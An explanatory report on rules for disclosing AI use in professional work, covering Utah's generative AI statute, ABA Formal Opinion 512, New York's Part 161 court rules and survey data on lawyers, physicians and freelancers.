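# Disclosing AI use in professional work: on request or by default

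## What AI-assisted work is, and what can trigger a duty to disclose it

Disclosing AI use in professional work means telling the people who rely on that work that an AI system helped produce it. Lawyers, doctors, journalists and researchers all use AI systems now, and their governing bodies have adopted different disclosure rules. Some rules require professionals to disclose AI use only when asked, while others require them to disclose it without being asked. Still others require no disclosure but hold professionals responsible for the work's accuracy.

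AI-assisted work is work that a professional delivers and answers for, part of which an AI system produced. Its recipient is whoever relies on it, such as a client, a court, a patient, a reader or an editor. The definition covers both a lawyer who rewrote every paragraph of a machine draft and one who skimmed the draft and signed it. People who work with AI notice the difference. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents said that work they had merely approved did not feel like theirs. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. The survey drew only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users, so it cannot show how common the feeling is.

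### What the tools do and how they fail

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text, then build an answer by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. This lets them do many professional tasks. A lawyer can use one to draft a contract or look for cases on a point of law. A doctor can use one to turn the recording of a consultation into a visit note, summarise a long chart, or list diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms.

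Professionals now commonly use AI in this way. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of the more than 700 lawyers surveyed use AI at work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice at the start of the year, up from 48% in 2024. Much of this use is paperwork. Some 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages, while 17% used it to assist diagnosis. In law, most firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme, according to an autumn 2025 survey described in LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). A lawyer at such a firm may have to decide alone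 what to tell a client.

Recipients have reason to care about AI use because AI systems can present false content, such as an invented court case, as real. This is called fabrication or, more popularly, hallucination. A convincing citation needs little more than party names, a court and a year, and a model can produce all of these whether or not the case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited non-existent cases from ChatGPT.

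Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, by Hicks's account. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. That may well be right for courts, where an opponent or a judge has a motive to look up each citation. But advice that a client reads and files away may never be checked this way, and the database cannot include errors in such advice.

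Fake citations are also the easiest legal errors to catch, since anyone can look a case up in a free database. Other errors can pass for ordinary legal writing and take more effort or skill to catch. Hicks's examples include a real case that does not support the point, a real case that a later court overturned, and a weak argument, such as a needless concession. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

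### Three situations that rules often confuse

Much of the muddle over disclosure comes from treating three situations as one.

Sometimes a client talks directly to a chatbot, with no professional involved, and may want to know whether a human is there at all. Chatbot statutes deal with this situation. One example is Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI that simulates conversation with a consumer under limited or no human oversight.

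A client who receives AI-assisted work, by contrast, knows that a lawyer or doctor is answering but cannot see how the answer was produced. A rule about chatbots will usually not cover this work, because a client reading a memo that a lawyer has corrected and signed is not conversing with a machine.

The remaining situation arises when a professional enters a client's data into a tool, which can happen before there is any work to deliver. The issue is confidentiality: who runs the tool, what happens to the data, and whether the client agreed. This can be separate from authorship. A lawyer who asks a model a general legal question without naming anyone has shared no client data, but may still deliver a memo that the model largely wrote. In the American Medical Association survey, 71% of doctors had concerns about patient privacy when AI tools came from outside their institution, compared with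 42% when the institution provided them.

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers and the people who hire them, and collected AI policies that clients had written. The policies focused on restrictions, particularly around data protection and privacy, and gave little guidance on which uses of AI were acceptable. A freelancer could follow such a policy fully and still not know whether to mention that a model wrote the first draft.

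One product can also raise several issues. A tool that records a consultation and writes the note both handles patient data and produces AI-assisted work, so a patient who agrees to the recording may not know that software writes the note. An AI-drafted reply to a patient's message is AI-assisted work if the doctor reads and edits it, but if nobody reads it before it is sent, the patient is in effect talking to a chatbot.

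### Four kinds of rule

An ask-triggered duty requires a professional to disclose AI use only if the recipient asks. Many people already behave this way where no rule binds them. Of the 41 freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 (39%) disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and 5 (12%) volunteered it. Several compared AI to office software, which people don't usually think to disclose.

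A proactive duty requires people to disclose AI use whether or not anyone asks. The duty is often limited. A rule may require disclosure only of material uses, meaning those that could reasonably affect a recipient's decision. It may also include a human-review exemption, which lifts the duty when a qualified person has reviewed the AI output. How much this exempts depends heavily on what counts as review, since approving a draft takes much less work than reworking it.

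A standing question is a question about AI use that a form, contract or rule puts to everyone. Journal submission forms are the usual example. The publisher Longwoods' policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, requires every author to disclose whether they used AI and asks those who did to describe how. Longwoods adapted it from the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has since added a section on AI in publishing (ICMJE, 2026). As with an ask-triggered duty, the disclosure answers a question, but no individual recipient has to think of asking it or risk seeming distrustful by doing so.

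A responsibility rule requires no disclosure but makes the signer answer for the accuracy of the work, however it was produced. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) takes this approach to court papers, with a model rule under which a signature certifies that the signer has checked for fabricated content. Many professionals would probably like this kind of rule. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI tools and their likelihood of adopting them. Physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first and new requirements to disclose AI use to patients last. But physicians are the ones who would have to disclose, and patients might rank the actions differently.

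The kinds can combine. The Longwoods policy puts a standing question to authors and also holds them responsible for whatever they submit.

Every duty to disclose has four parts: who owes it, to whom, about which uses, and when. Rules that look alike can differ in any of these.

The duty to disclose may fall on the individual professional, or on the firm or hospital that bought the tool. The difference matters because a doctor cannot disclose a tool without knowing it is there, and 9% of the physicians in the American Medical Association survey were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered. A disclosure may also reach one recipient and miss another. An author who answers a journal's question about AI use has told the editor, but whether readers learn of it depends on what the journal prints. Some respondents to Wei and colleagues described situations in which people would disclose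 AI use to colleagues but not to clients.

The hardest part of a disclosure rule to write is the part that says which uses it covers. Hwang and colleagues asked freelancers and clients which AI uses were minor and which were major. Both groups considered proofreading and grammar checks minor, but they disagreed about other uses. Clients all called idea generation major, while many freelancers thought it minor if it came early in a project. Freelancers considered AI-drafted emails minor, while clients said it depended on the recipient. So if a rule covers only material uses and lets professionals decide what is material, they will tend to disclose less than clients expect. Hwang and colleagues instead propose disclosure that increases with AI's role: none for minor uses, a brief note for supportive ones, a summary of the process where AI contributed substantially, and prior approval or an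 audit where AI did all the work. This approach would also suit those of Wei and colleagues' respondents who were cautiously open to disclosure. They generally preferred to explain how they had used AI, and feared that a label alone would deny them credit for their own contribution.

What a client can do about AI use depends on when they learn of it. If told before work begins, they can refuse the use of AI, set conditions or go elsewhere. If told on delivery, they can still decide how far to rely on the work. Once they have acted on the work, disclosure mostly helps to assign blame.

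### One memo under each rule

Suppose a client asks a lawyer whether she can end a commercial lease early. An AI model drafts a memo. The lawyer corrects it, removes a case that does not support the point, and sends it to the client. The client knows nothing about the firm's tools, and the disclosure rule in force determines how much she learns about the AI's role.

| Kind of rule | What the client learns | When |
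|---|---|---|
| Ask-triggered duty | Nothing unless she asks; if she does, that a model drafted the memo | When she asks, which may be after she has acted on the advice |
| Proactive duty | That a model drafted the memo, provided the use counts as material and no human-review exemption applies | Before work begins or with the memo, depending on the rule |
| Standing question | Whatever the question covers: the firm's general practice, or this memo in particular | When the firm answers, either on signing the contract or with each delivery |
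| Responsibility rule | Nothing about AI; the lawyer answers for the memo's accuracy | Possibly never, unless an error brings it to light |

The proactive duty looks like the most generous of the four, and in this example it could easily yield nothing. The lawyer is a qualified person and did review the draft, so a human-review exemption would lift the duty altogether. A standing question in the client's contract might serve her better, if she or someone in her position thought to include one. But a firm that answers "we sometimes use AI" at the start of the engagement has told her little about this memo. The responsibility rule leaves her ignorant of the model, and also gives the lawyer a strong reason to have removed that unsupported case. (New York's version covers papers for a court; the table imagines the same approach for advice to clients.)

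### Three tests for a disclosure rule

One test of a disclosure rule is whether it respects the recipient's choices. A client who objects to AI on principle, or thinks a machine draft should cost less, needs to know early enough to say so. Other clients would rather not hear about it. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use proactively, while 40.7% thought disclosure unnecessary. Only 8.6% of workers said they would disclose proactively. Any single default will disappoint some people, and the case for it depends partly on how easily those with the minority preference can get what they want.

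Trust also bears on whether professionals should have a duty to disclose. The trust penalty is the fall in trust in a person or text when someone discloses AI use. Research that Hwang and colleagues review suggests that an AI label alone can change how credible readers find identical content. If the penalty is large, a duty to disclose puts honest professionals at a disadvantage to those who stay silent, but professionals have an incentive to disclose if the penalty is small or if being found out later does more damage.

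The last test is whether the rule leads anyone to verify the work, meaning to check it against sources or facts. The professional can do this before delivery, or the recipient can do it afterwards. Disclosure may prompt the recipient to check, but only as far as the recipient is able. A client who learns that a model drafted her legal memo can check whether the cited cases exist. She is much less able to tell whether the memo concedes a point she could have kept, because that takes the kind of judgment she hired a lawyer for.

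## Telling on request: Utah's statute and lawyers' duties to clients

In March 2024 Utah became the first US state to pass a law specifically on generative AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025). The law included a duty to disclose AI use when asked, which the legislature narrowed a year later. Lawyers also have a separate duty under professional ethics to answer their clients' questions, and it covers much that the Utah statute leaves out.

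### From the 2024 Act to the present text

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created two disclosure duties. Anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person, in connection with any statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, had to disclose the AI if that person asked. People in regulated occupations, which require a state licence or certification, had to disclose it unprompted, at the start of a conversation or before a written exchange. The Act also barred businesses accused of breaking consumer protection law from arguing in their defence that the AI had made the offending statement.

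The duty to disclose AI use unprompted applied equally to a hairdresser whose chatbot took bookings and a psychologist whose chatbot discussed symptoms. Davis Polk reports that Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the Act and its amendments, said the wording covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do consumers much harm. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) repealed and replaced the old section from 7 May 2025.

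| | 2024 Act | Present text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as generative AI | A trained system that interacts with a person and produces unscripted output with limited or no human oversight | The same, but the system must be designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer |
| Who must answer a question | Anyone using AI to interact with a person in connection with a statute the Division enforces | A supplier, in a consumer transaction |
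| What counts as a question | The person "asked or prompted" | The person makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or AI |
| When regulated occupations must disclose unprompted | Whenever a person receiving services interacts with AI | Only when that interaction is high-risk |
| Safe harbour | None | Covers AI that identifies itself at the outset and throughout |

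The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the duty to answer used to cover dealings between businesses and with employees, but now covers only consumer transactions, which exclude sales of securities and insurance. A company that asks whether its supplier's chatbot is human therefore has no right to an answer under this statute. Davis Polk adds that the new definition of generative AI leaves out routine appointment reminders, even if AI writes them.

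An interaction is high-risk under the Utah Code if it involves collecting sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data. It is also high-risk if it provides personalised recommendations, advice or information, such as financial, legal, medical or mental health advice, that someone could reasonably rely on to make a significant personal decision. The Division can add other uses by rule.

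Either test is enough to require disclosure, but two published summaries, Davis Polk's and *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), join the tests with "and". For example, if a dental clinic's chatbot asks new patients about their allergies but gives no advice, the statute's wording requires the dentist to disclose the AI unprompted. A dentist who relied on either summary would conclude that they didn't have to.

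The safe harbour protects a business from enforcement if its AI clearly and conspicuously identifies itself as generative AI, an AI assistant or not human, at the outset and throughout the interaction. A business that labels its chatbot this way doesn't have to worry whether the software will recognise a clear and unambiguous question. Labelling is probably also cheaper, so a law that requires suppliers to disclose only on request gives them a good reason to disclose by default.

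The Division's director can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation. The Division can also sue, and a court can then impose fines up to the same amount, order the business to give up money it made through the violation, and give that money to the people it injured. Breaking such an order can cost up to $5,000 per violation. Consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves, as Davis Polk points out. Someone who gets a false answer has to rely on the Division to act or find a remedy in another law.

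Utah took a different approach to mental health chatbots in another 2025 law. According to Gluck, the chatbot must disclose that it is not human before a user first gets access, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The combination makes sense because people may forget the first notice, and a user who begins to wonder halfway through a conversation needs an answer then.

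As the text stands, the disclosure duties continue after 1 July 2027, although both Davis Polk and Gluck describe the Act as due for repeal that month. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) applies that date only to Chapter 72 of the relevant title, which sets up the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a programme for testing AI products. The disclosure duties are in Chapter 77. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), which lists provisions that will lapse unless legislators act in the 2027 session, includes Chapter 72 but not Chapter 77. The lapse would leave some gaps in Chapter 77, which borrows a definition from Chapter 72 and gives the Office a part in making rules.

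### Documents that a person delivers

Utah's law is about interacting with AI, so it probably does not cover a document that a human delivers, such as the lease memo. The lawyer's corrections also make it hard to describe the memo as output with "limited or no human oversight". A lawyer who only skimmed the draft would have a weaker argument about oversight, but the client still would not have interacted with AI.

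Whether the statute applies to written exchanges is more debatable. Suppose a client sends a consultant ten messages in a day, and the consultant has a model write every reply and only glances at each one before sending it. The consultant sends the replies, but the client is having something very close to a conversation with AI. The case for applying the statute gets stronger the less the consultant reads.

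Utah's duty to disclose AI use without being asked may not cover lawyers. The duty applies to regulated occupations, which the statute defines as those the Department of Commerce regulates, and the state Supreme Court regulates Utah's lawyers. The exclusion seems to follow from this definition, though it is odd because the statute lists legal advice as an example of a high-risk use. A law firm with a chatbot on its website might still have to disclose that the chatbot is AI when someone clearly asks, if the firm counts as a supplier in a consumer transaction. The Department of Commerce does license Utah's doctors, so the duty to disclose without being asked applies to them when a patient talks to AI about a medical problem.

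### Silence, false answers and half-truths

Where no special disclosure rule applies, general law still limits what a professional can tell a client. In an ordinary commercial deal, American law often allows one side to stay silent about facts the other has not asked about, but it does not allow lies or half-truths (accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out).

The classic US case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1817. Organ, a New Orleans merchant, learned before most of the city that the War of 1812 was over, which meant that tobacco prices would rise. He arranged to buy a large quantity from Laidlaw's firm. One of the sellers asked whether he knew of any news that might raise its value, and Organ apparently did not tell him. The Court held that a buyer had no duty to volunteer such news, but that neither side could say or do anything to mislead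 the other. It sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had misled the seller. Organ was free to keep quiet until the seller asked, but his silence after that might have been a deception.

The Court drew a similar line in *Macquarie v. Moab*, a 2024 case about what companies must tell investors. It held that a pure omission does not violate the anti-fraud rule at issue, but a half-truth can. The opinion illustrates the difference by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

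A consultant who sends a client a report drafted by an AI model, without saying so, has made a pure omission. If the cover letter says "our senior team prepared this report", when the team only checked it, the letter looks more like a half-truth. Utah's consumer law makes a similar distinction. In many of the deceptive practices it lists, a supplier knowingly and falsely "indicates" something, such as that a product is of a particular quality or grade. A firm that advertised reports written entirely by its own specialists, and then sold machine drafts, could well be engaging in one of these practices.

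These rules give clients only limited protection. Someone who sues for fraud usually has to show that the lie was material, that they relied on it and that it caused them a loss. A client who asked about AI and got a false answer, but received good advice, may have no loss to claim for. Lawyers and doctors do take a greater legal risk by staying silent than merchants do, because the law expects people in positions of trust to volunteer some information. Courts have worked out how much mainly in cases about informed consent.

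Professional discipline fills part of the gap. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Rule 8.4(c) forbids dishonesty, deceit and misrepresentation, and a regulator can enforce it without proving that the client lost money.

### What ABA Opinion 512 requires

The ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out that the opinion does not bind lawyers, since discipline is up to each state. It is still a natural starting point for a lawyer whose state has issued no guidance.

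The committee said that lawyers must disclose their AI practices if a client asks "how they conducted their work", asks whether they used generative AI, or expressly requires disclosure in the terms of the engagement. Mitchell Williams' *Must a Lawyer Disclose Generative AI Use to Their Client* (2024), a law firm's commentary, quotes the passage. The duty rests mainly on Model Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to comply with reasonable requests for information and to explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions.

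The committee also described situations in which lawyers must raise the subject themselves.

One reason to tell a client about AI is confidentiality, because a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that might expose it. The committee was particularly worried about tools that learn from what users type, since one client's information might surface in an answer to someone else. The New York City Bar's ethics committee drew a related distinction in its 2024 guidance between closed systems built on a firm's protected databases and tools such as ChatGPT that may share what users enter (NY Daily Record, 2024). A lawyer with a well-protected closed system may never need this consent, and so may never have this reason to mention AI.

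Lawyers must also consult clients when AI use is relevant to the basis or reasonableness of the fee. If a lawyer charges by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing a model to draft a pleading, the committee thinks the lawyer can bill those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft. A flat fee that was fair when the work took two days may be unreasonable if the work now takes an hour.

Lawyers must also tell clients when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case. The committee's examples include using AI to predict how a lawsuit will turn out or to help select a jury. It reasoned that clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool.

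This leaves the lawyer's duty to disclose unclear in the case of the lease memo. Whether to end a commercial lease early is clearly a significant decision for the client, and a model drafted the advice. But the lawyer corrected the draft and could reasonably argue that the judgment in the final memo was human. The duty would be much clearer if the lawyer had instead asked the model for the odds of winning a dispute with the landlord and passed on its figure. The committee wrote that no one could catalogue every situation in which lawyers must tell clients about AI, and left other cases to be decided on their facts.

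### What counts as asking

To trigger disclosure under Utah's statute, a consumer must clearly ask whether they are dealing with a human. Under Opinion 512, a client only has to ask how the lawyer did the work. The ordinary questions below show how far apart these standards are. Neither the statute nor the opinion discusses these questions, so the answers are interpretations of the two texts.

The question "Did you write this yourself?" would probably not trigger Utah's duty to disclose if a client asked it about a report, because it concerns who wrote a document. It comes closer if a consumer types it to a chatbot mid-conversation, although a supplier could argue that the consumer was asking about copying. A lawyer has to answer it, since it is plainly about how the work was done. A "yes" is false if the lawyer skimmed a machine draft and signed it. If the lawyer rewrote every paragraph,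 a "yes" is harder to classify, because it gives a fair picture of the effort involved but leaves the client believing that no machine took part. The client may also have been asking something else, such as whether a junior colleague did the work. The lawyer can easily avoid the problem by saying that a model produced the first draft and the lawyer rewrote it.

A client who asks "How was this done so fast?" is nowhere near making a clear and unambiguous request in Utah's sense, and the question may just be a compliment. But the client is almost literally asking how the lawyer conducted the work, so the wording of Opinion 512 calls for an honest account. A reply that the firm gave the matter priority may be true, but it is a half-truth if a model did most of the drafting. Some lawyers will still find it excessive to treat a pleasantry as a formal request. The question matters more if the client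 is paying a flat fee, because the answer bears on whether the price was reasonable.

Utah's statute places the duty to disclose on the supplier, usually a business that acts through its staff, so a clear question to a receptionist ought to count. Law firms are in a similar position, because the Model Rules make lawyers responsible for supervising nonlawyer staff. But a secretary may not know the answer. A secretary who tells a client that "our lawyers write everything" may sincerely believe it, but the client will still be misled. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates that state's lawyers, suggests in its guide to AI that firms designate a knowledgeable contact. The secretary can then pass the question to that person.

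A client may not ask about AI use until after paying. Utah's statute requires the supplier to disclose that the individual "is interacting" with AI, and the present tense may mean that the duty ends with the conversation. The state's general ban on deceptive practices covers conduct "before, during, or after the transaction", so a false answer after payment could still violate it. Paying a lawyer's bill does not end the relationship if the matter continues. If the matter has ended, the lawyer's duty to keep the client informed is weaker, but the rule against dishonesty still applies. A former client can still use the answer to dispute the fee or to have another lawyer check the advice.

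The narrow standard makes more sense for chatbots than for lawyers. A supplier can program a chatbot to recognise "am I talking to a human?" far more reliably than to detect mild suspicion, and a business facing fines deserves to know what will trigger them. But a lawyer can ask the client what they mean. Clients who know little about AI are also the least likely to phrase a question in the required way.

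### Boilerplate consent and the client's own terms

A firm might try to handle disclosure in its engagement letter, which sets out the terms on which it will act. In April 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force suggested that lawyers who plan to use generative AI consider this approach, and offered sample wording. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *New York Bar Association New AI Guidance Part 2* (2024), the clause begins with a notice that "we may use generative AI tools and technology", and the client should acknowledge receiving it.

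Under Opinion 512, a general clause like this is not enough where the lawyer needs informed consent. The client must be told why the lawyer wants to use the tool, what information will go into it, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit. A client who reads only what the firm "may" do learns none of this and so cannot weigh the risk. Clients also usually get the clause before the work begins, when neither side knows which documents will turn out to be sensitive.

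General wording can still be useful as notice. The Illinois ARDC agrees with the ABA that consent must be informed where lawyers need it, and also provides a sample notice of AI practices that firms can put in engagement papers or on their websites. Clients who read such a notice at least learn that there is something to ask about. But they might not ask if they assume the notice covers everything, and they might stop reading these notices if every firm sends the same paragraph.

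Clients can do better than asking each time by putting a disclosure requirement in their own written terms. Many large companies give their law firms outside counsel guidelines on matters such as billing and staffing. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to disclose AI use if those guidelines or the engagement agreement expressly call for it. A company's legal department can therefore write one explicit clause that obliges every firm it hires to disclose AI use without being asked.

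A clause that covers only data protection would not address authorship, the same weakness that Hwang and colleagues found in the policies clients gave to freelancers. Asking whether a firm uses AI would reveal little, since nearly every firm will soon answer yes. A more useful clause would require the firm to state, with each piece of work, which parts a model drafted and who checked them.

A person with a single lease problem will not have outside counsel guidelines, but she can ask for a sentence in the engagement letter requiring the lawyer to tell her whenever AI drafts any part of the advice. Few clients will think to ask, which is a weakness of relying on contracts, but asking costs nothing and a lawyer would have trouble explaining a refusal.

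### Guidance since Opinion 512

State guidance on telling clients about AI use was already inconsistent in 2024. Mitchell Williams found that some states did not require consent as long as the lawyer disclosed no confidential information, while others advised lawyers to consider telling clients that they intended to use AI. Many had no position. A lawyer licensed in two states could therefore face different expectations for the same memo.

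Two articles gave conflicting accounts of the New York task force's report. Law360's *NYSBA Warns Of Risks To Confidentiality Posed By AI* (2024) reported that, according to the task force, lawyers should advise clients when they use AI tools in their cases. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *New York's Legal Leaders Issue AI Ethics Guidelines* concluded that the report did not direct lawyers to inform clients or obtain their consent. The most likely explanation is the report's soft wording. If a report tells lawyers to "consider" a statement in the engagement letter, one reader can take that as advice to disclose and another as permission not to.

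Arizona's guidance, as summarised in Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, has a more definite test. Lawyers need not tell clients about every use of AI, but must disclose any use the client would need to know about to make an informed decision. This is close to the idea of material use, and has the same weakness as any materiality test that professionals apply to their own work, because the lawyer decides what the client would need to know.

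Mitchell Williams predicted in 2024 that the issue of disclosing AI use to clients would fade, arguing that lawyers may once have asked clients before using email or Microsoft Word but would not think of it now. The comparison is partly right, since a bare statement that a firm uses AI becomes less informative as more firms use it. But unlike Word, a model can produce legal arguments and made-up cases, so how a lawyer used a model can matter a good deal even if every lawyer has one.

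On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They include a separate guideline, 4A, on "Communication, Disclosure, and Consent", and a glossary entry for "material use". They devote about nine pages of commentary to candour to courts but at most one to communicating with clients. The guidelines are advice to New York lawyers and do not amend the state's binding rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes.

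Lawyers' duties around AI use may affect clients most through billing. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, lawyers should not charge clients for time saved by AI or time spent learning a new tool. A lawyer who follows this advice will sometimes send a surprisingly small bill for a long document. The client may then ask how the lawyer finished so fast, and the lawyer will have to answer.

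The New York City Bar has moved towards firmer rules. In 2024 its ethics committee preferred "guardrails" to "hard-and-fast restrictions" because strict rules could hold back a developing technology. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that in August 2026 another City Bar committee called for a national framework within the Model Rules. An ethics opinion only interprets the rules, whereas a new Model Rule would bind lawyers in every state that adopted it. It could also reduce the differences between states, although states are free to alter the text.

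Other recent guidance deals more with what lawyers may use AI for. Also in August, the City Bar advised that lawyers who have permission may use AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with people who are not their clients, but cautioned that they may be wiser not to, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*. In December the Florida Bar proposed an advisory opinion on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. If lawyers follow it, people negotiating with a Florida law firm should have less reason to ask whether they are dealing with a human.

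## Court filings: disclosure, or a signature that vouches for the work

Courts are better placed than clients to deal with AI-assisted work. A judge can order a lawyer to explain how they prepared a document, look up the cases it cites, and punish the lawyer if one does not exist. The Civil Justice Council advises on civil justice in England and Wales. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, lists the ways a court there can respond to false material, including public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

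Courts also want less from disclosure than clients do. A judge doesn't pay for the brief and can't take the work to another lawyer, so he or she mainly cares whether the brief is accurate. A rule that holds the signing lawyer responsible for the brief is therefore more attractive to courts than to clients. Many judges have required disclosure anyway, and their rules conflict, sometimes within a single section of one court.

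### No disclosure unless the court asks

The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) do not require lawyers to disclose that they used a chatbot unless a court or tribunal asks. The reasoning is that a lawyer who has followed the guidelines, above all by checking the output for accuracy, has already dealt with the main risks. An appropriately qualified person must do the checking. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer is not enough, because chatbots sometimes confirm false information.

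The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) has applied across the country's courts since 1 October 2024. It covers lawyers, prosecutors, witnesses and people who represent themselves. They do not have to declare AI use in advance, but they must be ready to identify which parts of a document contain AI output and to explain how they verified it. A court with grounds to believe that someone used AI can ask whether they did, and can require the answer in an affidavit (a sworn written statement). Nobody may use one AI tool to verify the output of another. A court can order people who break these rules to pay costs, and can disregard their documents or give them less weight. Lawyers also risk professional discipline.

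This duty to disclose when asked is much stronger than Utah's. The court does not need to word its question in a particular way, and a false answer under oath is a serious matter. But the power to ask helps mainly with errors that someone already suspects. A judge who cannot find a cited source has grounds to ask about AI, but a needless concession gives no such grounds, and the opposing side has no reason to mention it because it benefits.

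### New York's Part 161

New York combines a similar power to ask with a detailed explanation of what a signature means. The New York State Unified Court System added Part 161 to its administrative rules on 25 March 2026, effective 1 June.

Section 161.1 applies the policy to all of the state's courts, in civil and criminal cases.

Section 161.2 defines the two main terms. The draft covered only generative AI, but the final version covers AI in general, so a lawyer need not work out whether a tool is generative. A "paper" is a brief, memorandum, affidavit, pleading or other document that a lawyer or party prepares for a court. The definition excludes anything a party offers as evidence. This exclusion is awkward for affidavits, which are listed as papers but often serve as evidence too.

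Under Section 161.3, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose that use "upon submitting papers". The stated reason is that the same duties apply to every submission, whatever tools the signer used.

Section 161.4 lets individual courts adopt their own AI rules and encourages them to use a model rule. Judges keep considerable freedom because "should not" and "encouraged" are weaker than a command. The policy came from the New York Unified Court System's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of judges, lawyers, academics and officials. Its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) explains that the committee wanted to discourage unduly restrictive rules while respecting judges' independence. A careful lawyer will therefore check the particular judge's rules before filing.

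Under existing law, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. The model rule adds that signers who used AI must carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they did this review and that the paper contains no fabrications. The rule also covers papers that one party serves on another, and a court can sanction a signer who violates it.

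The certificate covers the result as well as the review, so a lawyer who checked carelessly cannot defend themselves by saying they checked. But it covers only fabricated or fictitious material, so a real case that does not support the point falls under the older duties alone. The signature also doesn't show whether AI was used, because only people who used AI give the extra certificate, and they give it by signing exactly as everyone else does.

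The words "upon submitting papers" limit the policy against disclosure to the moment of filing. The committee pointed out in an October 2025 memorandum that a court can still ask about AI later, when it inquires into a suspected fabrication. Part 161 also does not affect lawyers' duties to their clients. Under ABA Opinion 512, a New York lawyer may have to disclose AI use to a client who asks, even if the judge never hears of it.

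### Rules that require disclosure with the filing

The first US disclosure orders came soon after *Mata v. Avianca*. In May 2023, the same month the judge in that case ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, a federal judge in northern Illinois began requiring parties to disclose any use of generative AI for research or drafting. On 6 June, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they had verified every citation.

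Judge Brantley Starr, in Texas, instead required lawyers to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case, promising either that AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted. He argued that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law, while AI systems have no allegiance to any client or to the truth. Because the certificate was a promise about future filings, it could not show how a lawyer had prepared any particular one.

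The Advisory Committee included these orders in a survey of AI rules, based on a list last updated in June 2025. It published no totals, but the survey has 90 entries, five from outside the United States. Some rules appear twice, many fall into more than one category, and seven fall into none.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the filer must reveal AI use | 61 | A practice direction of June 2023 in Manitoba, Canada, requires court materials to indicate how the filer used AI |
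| Certification: the filer must specifically certify that they checked the output | 43 | A federal judge in New Jersey requires filers to certify that a human diligently reviewed the AI's work |
| Prohibition: the filer may not use AI, sometimes with exceptions | 6 | A federal judge in northern Ohio bans AI from filings but allows legal databases and ordinary search engines |
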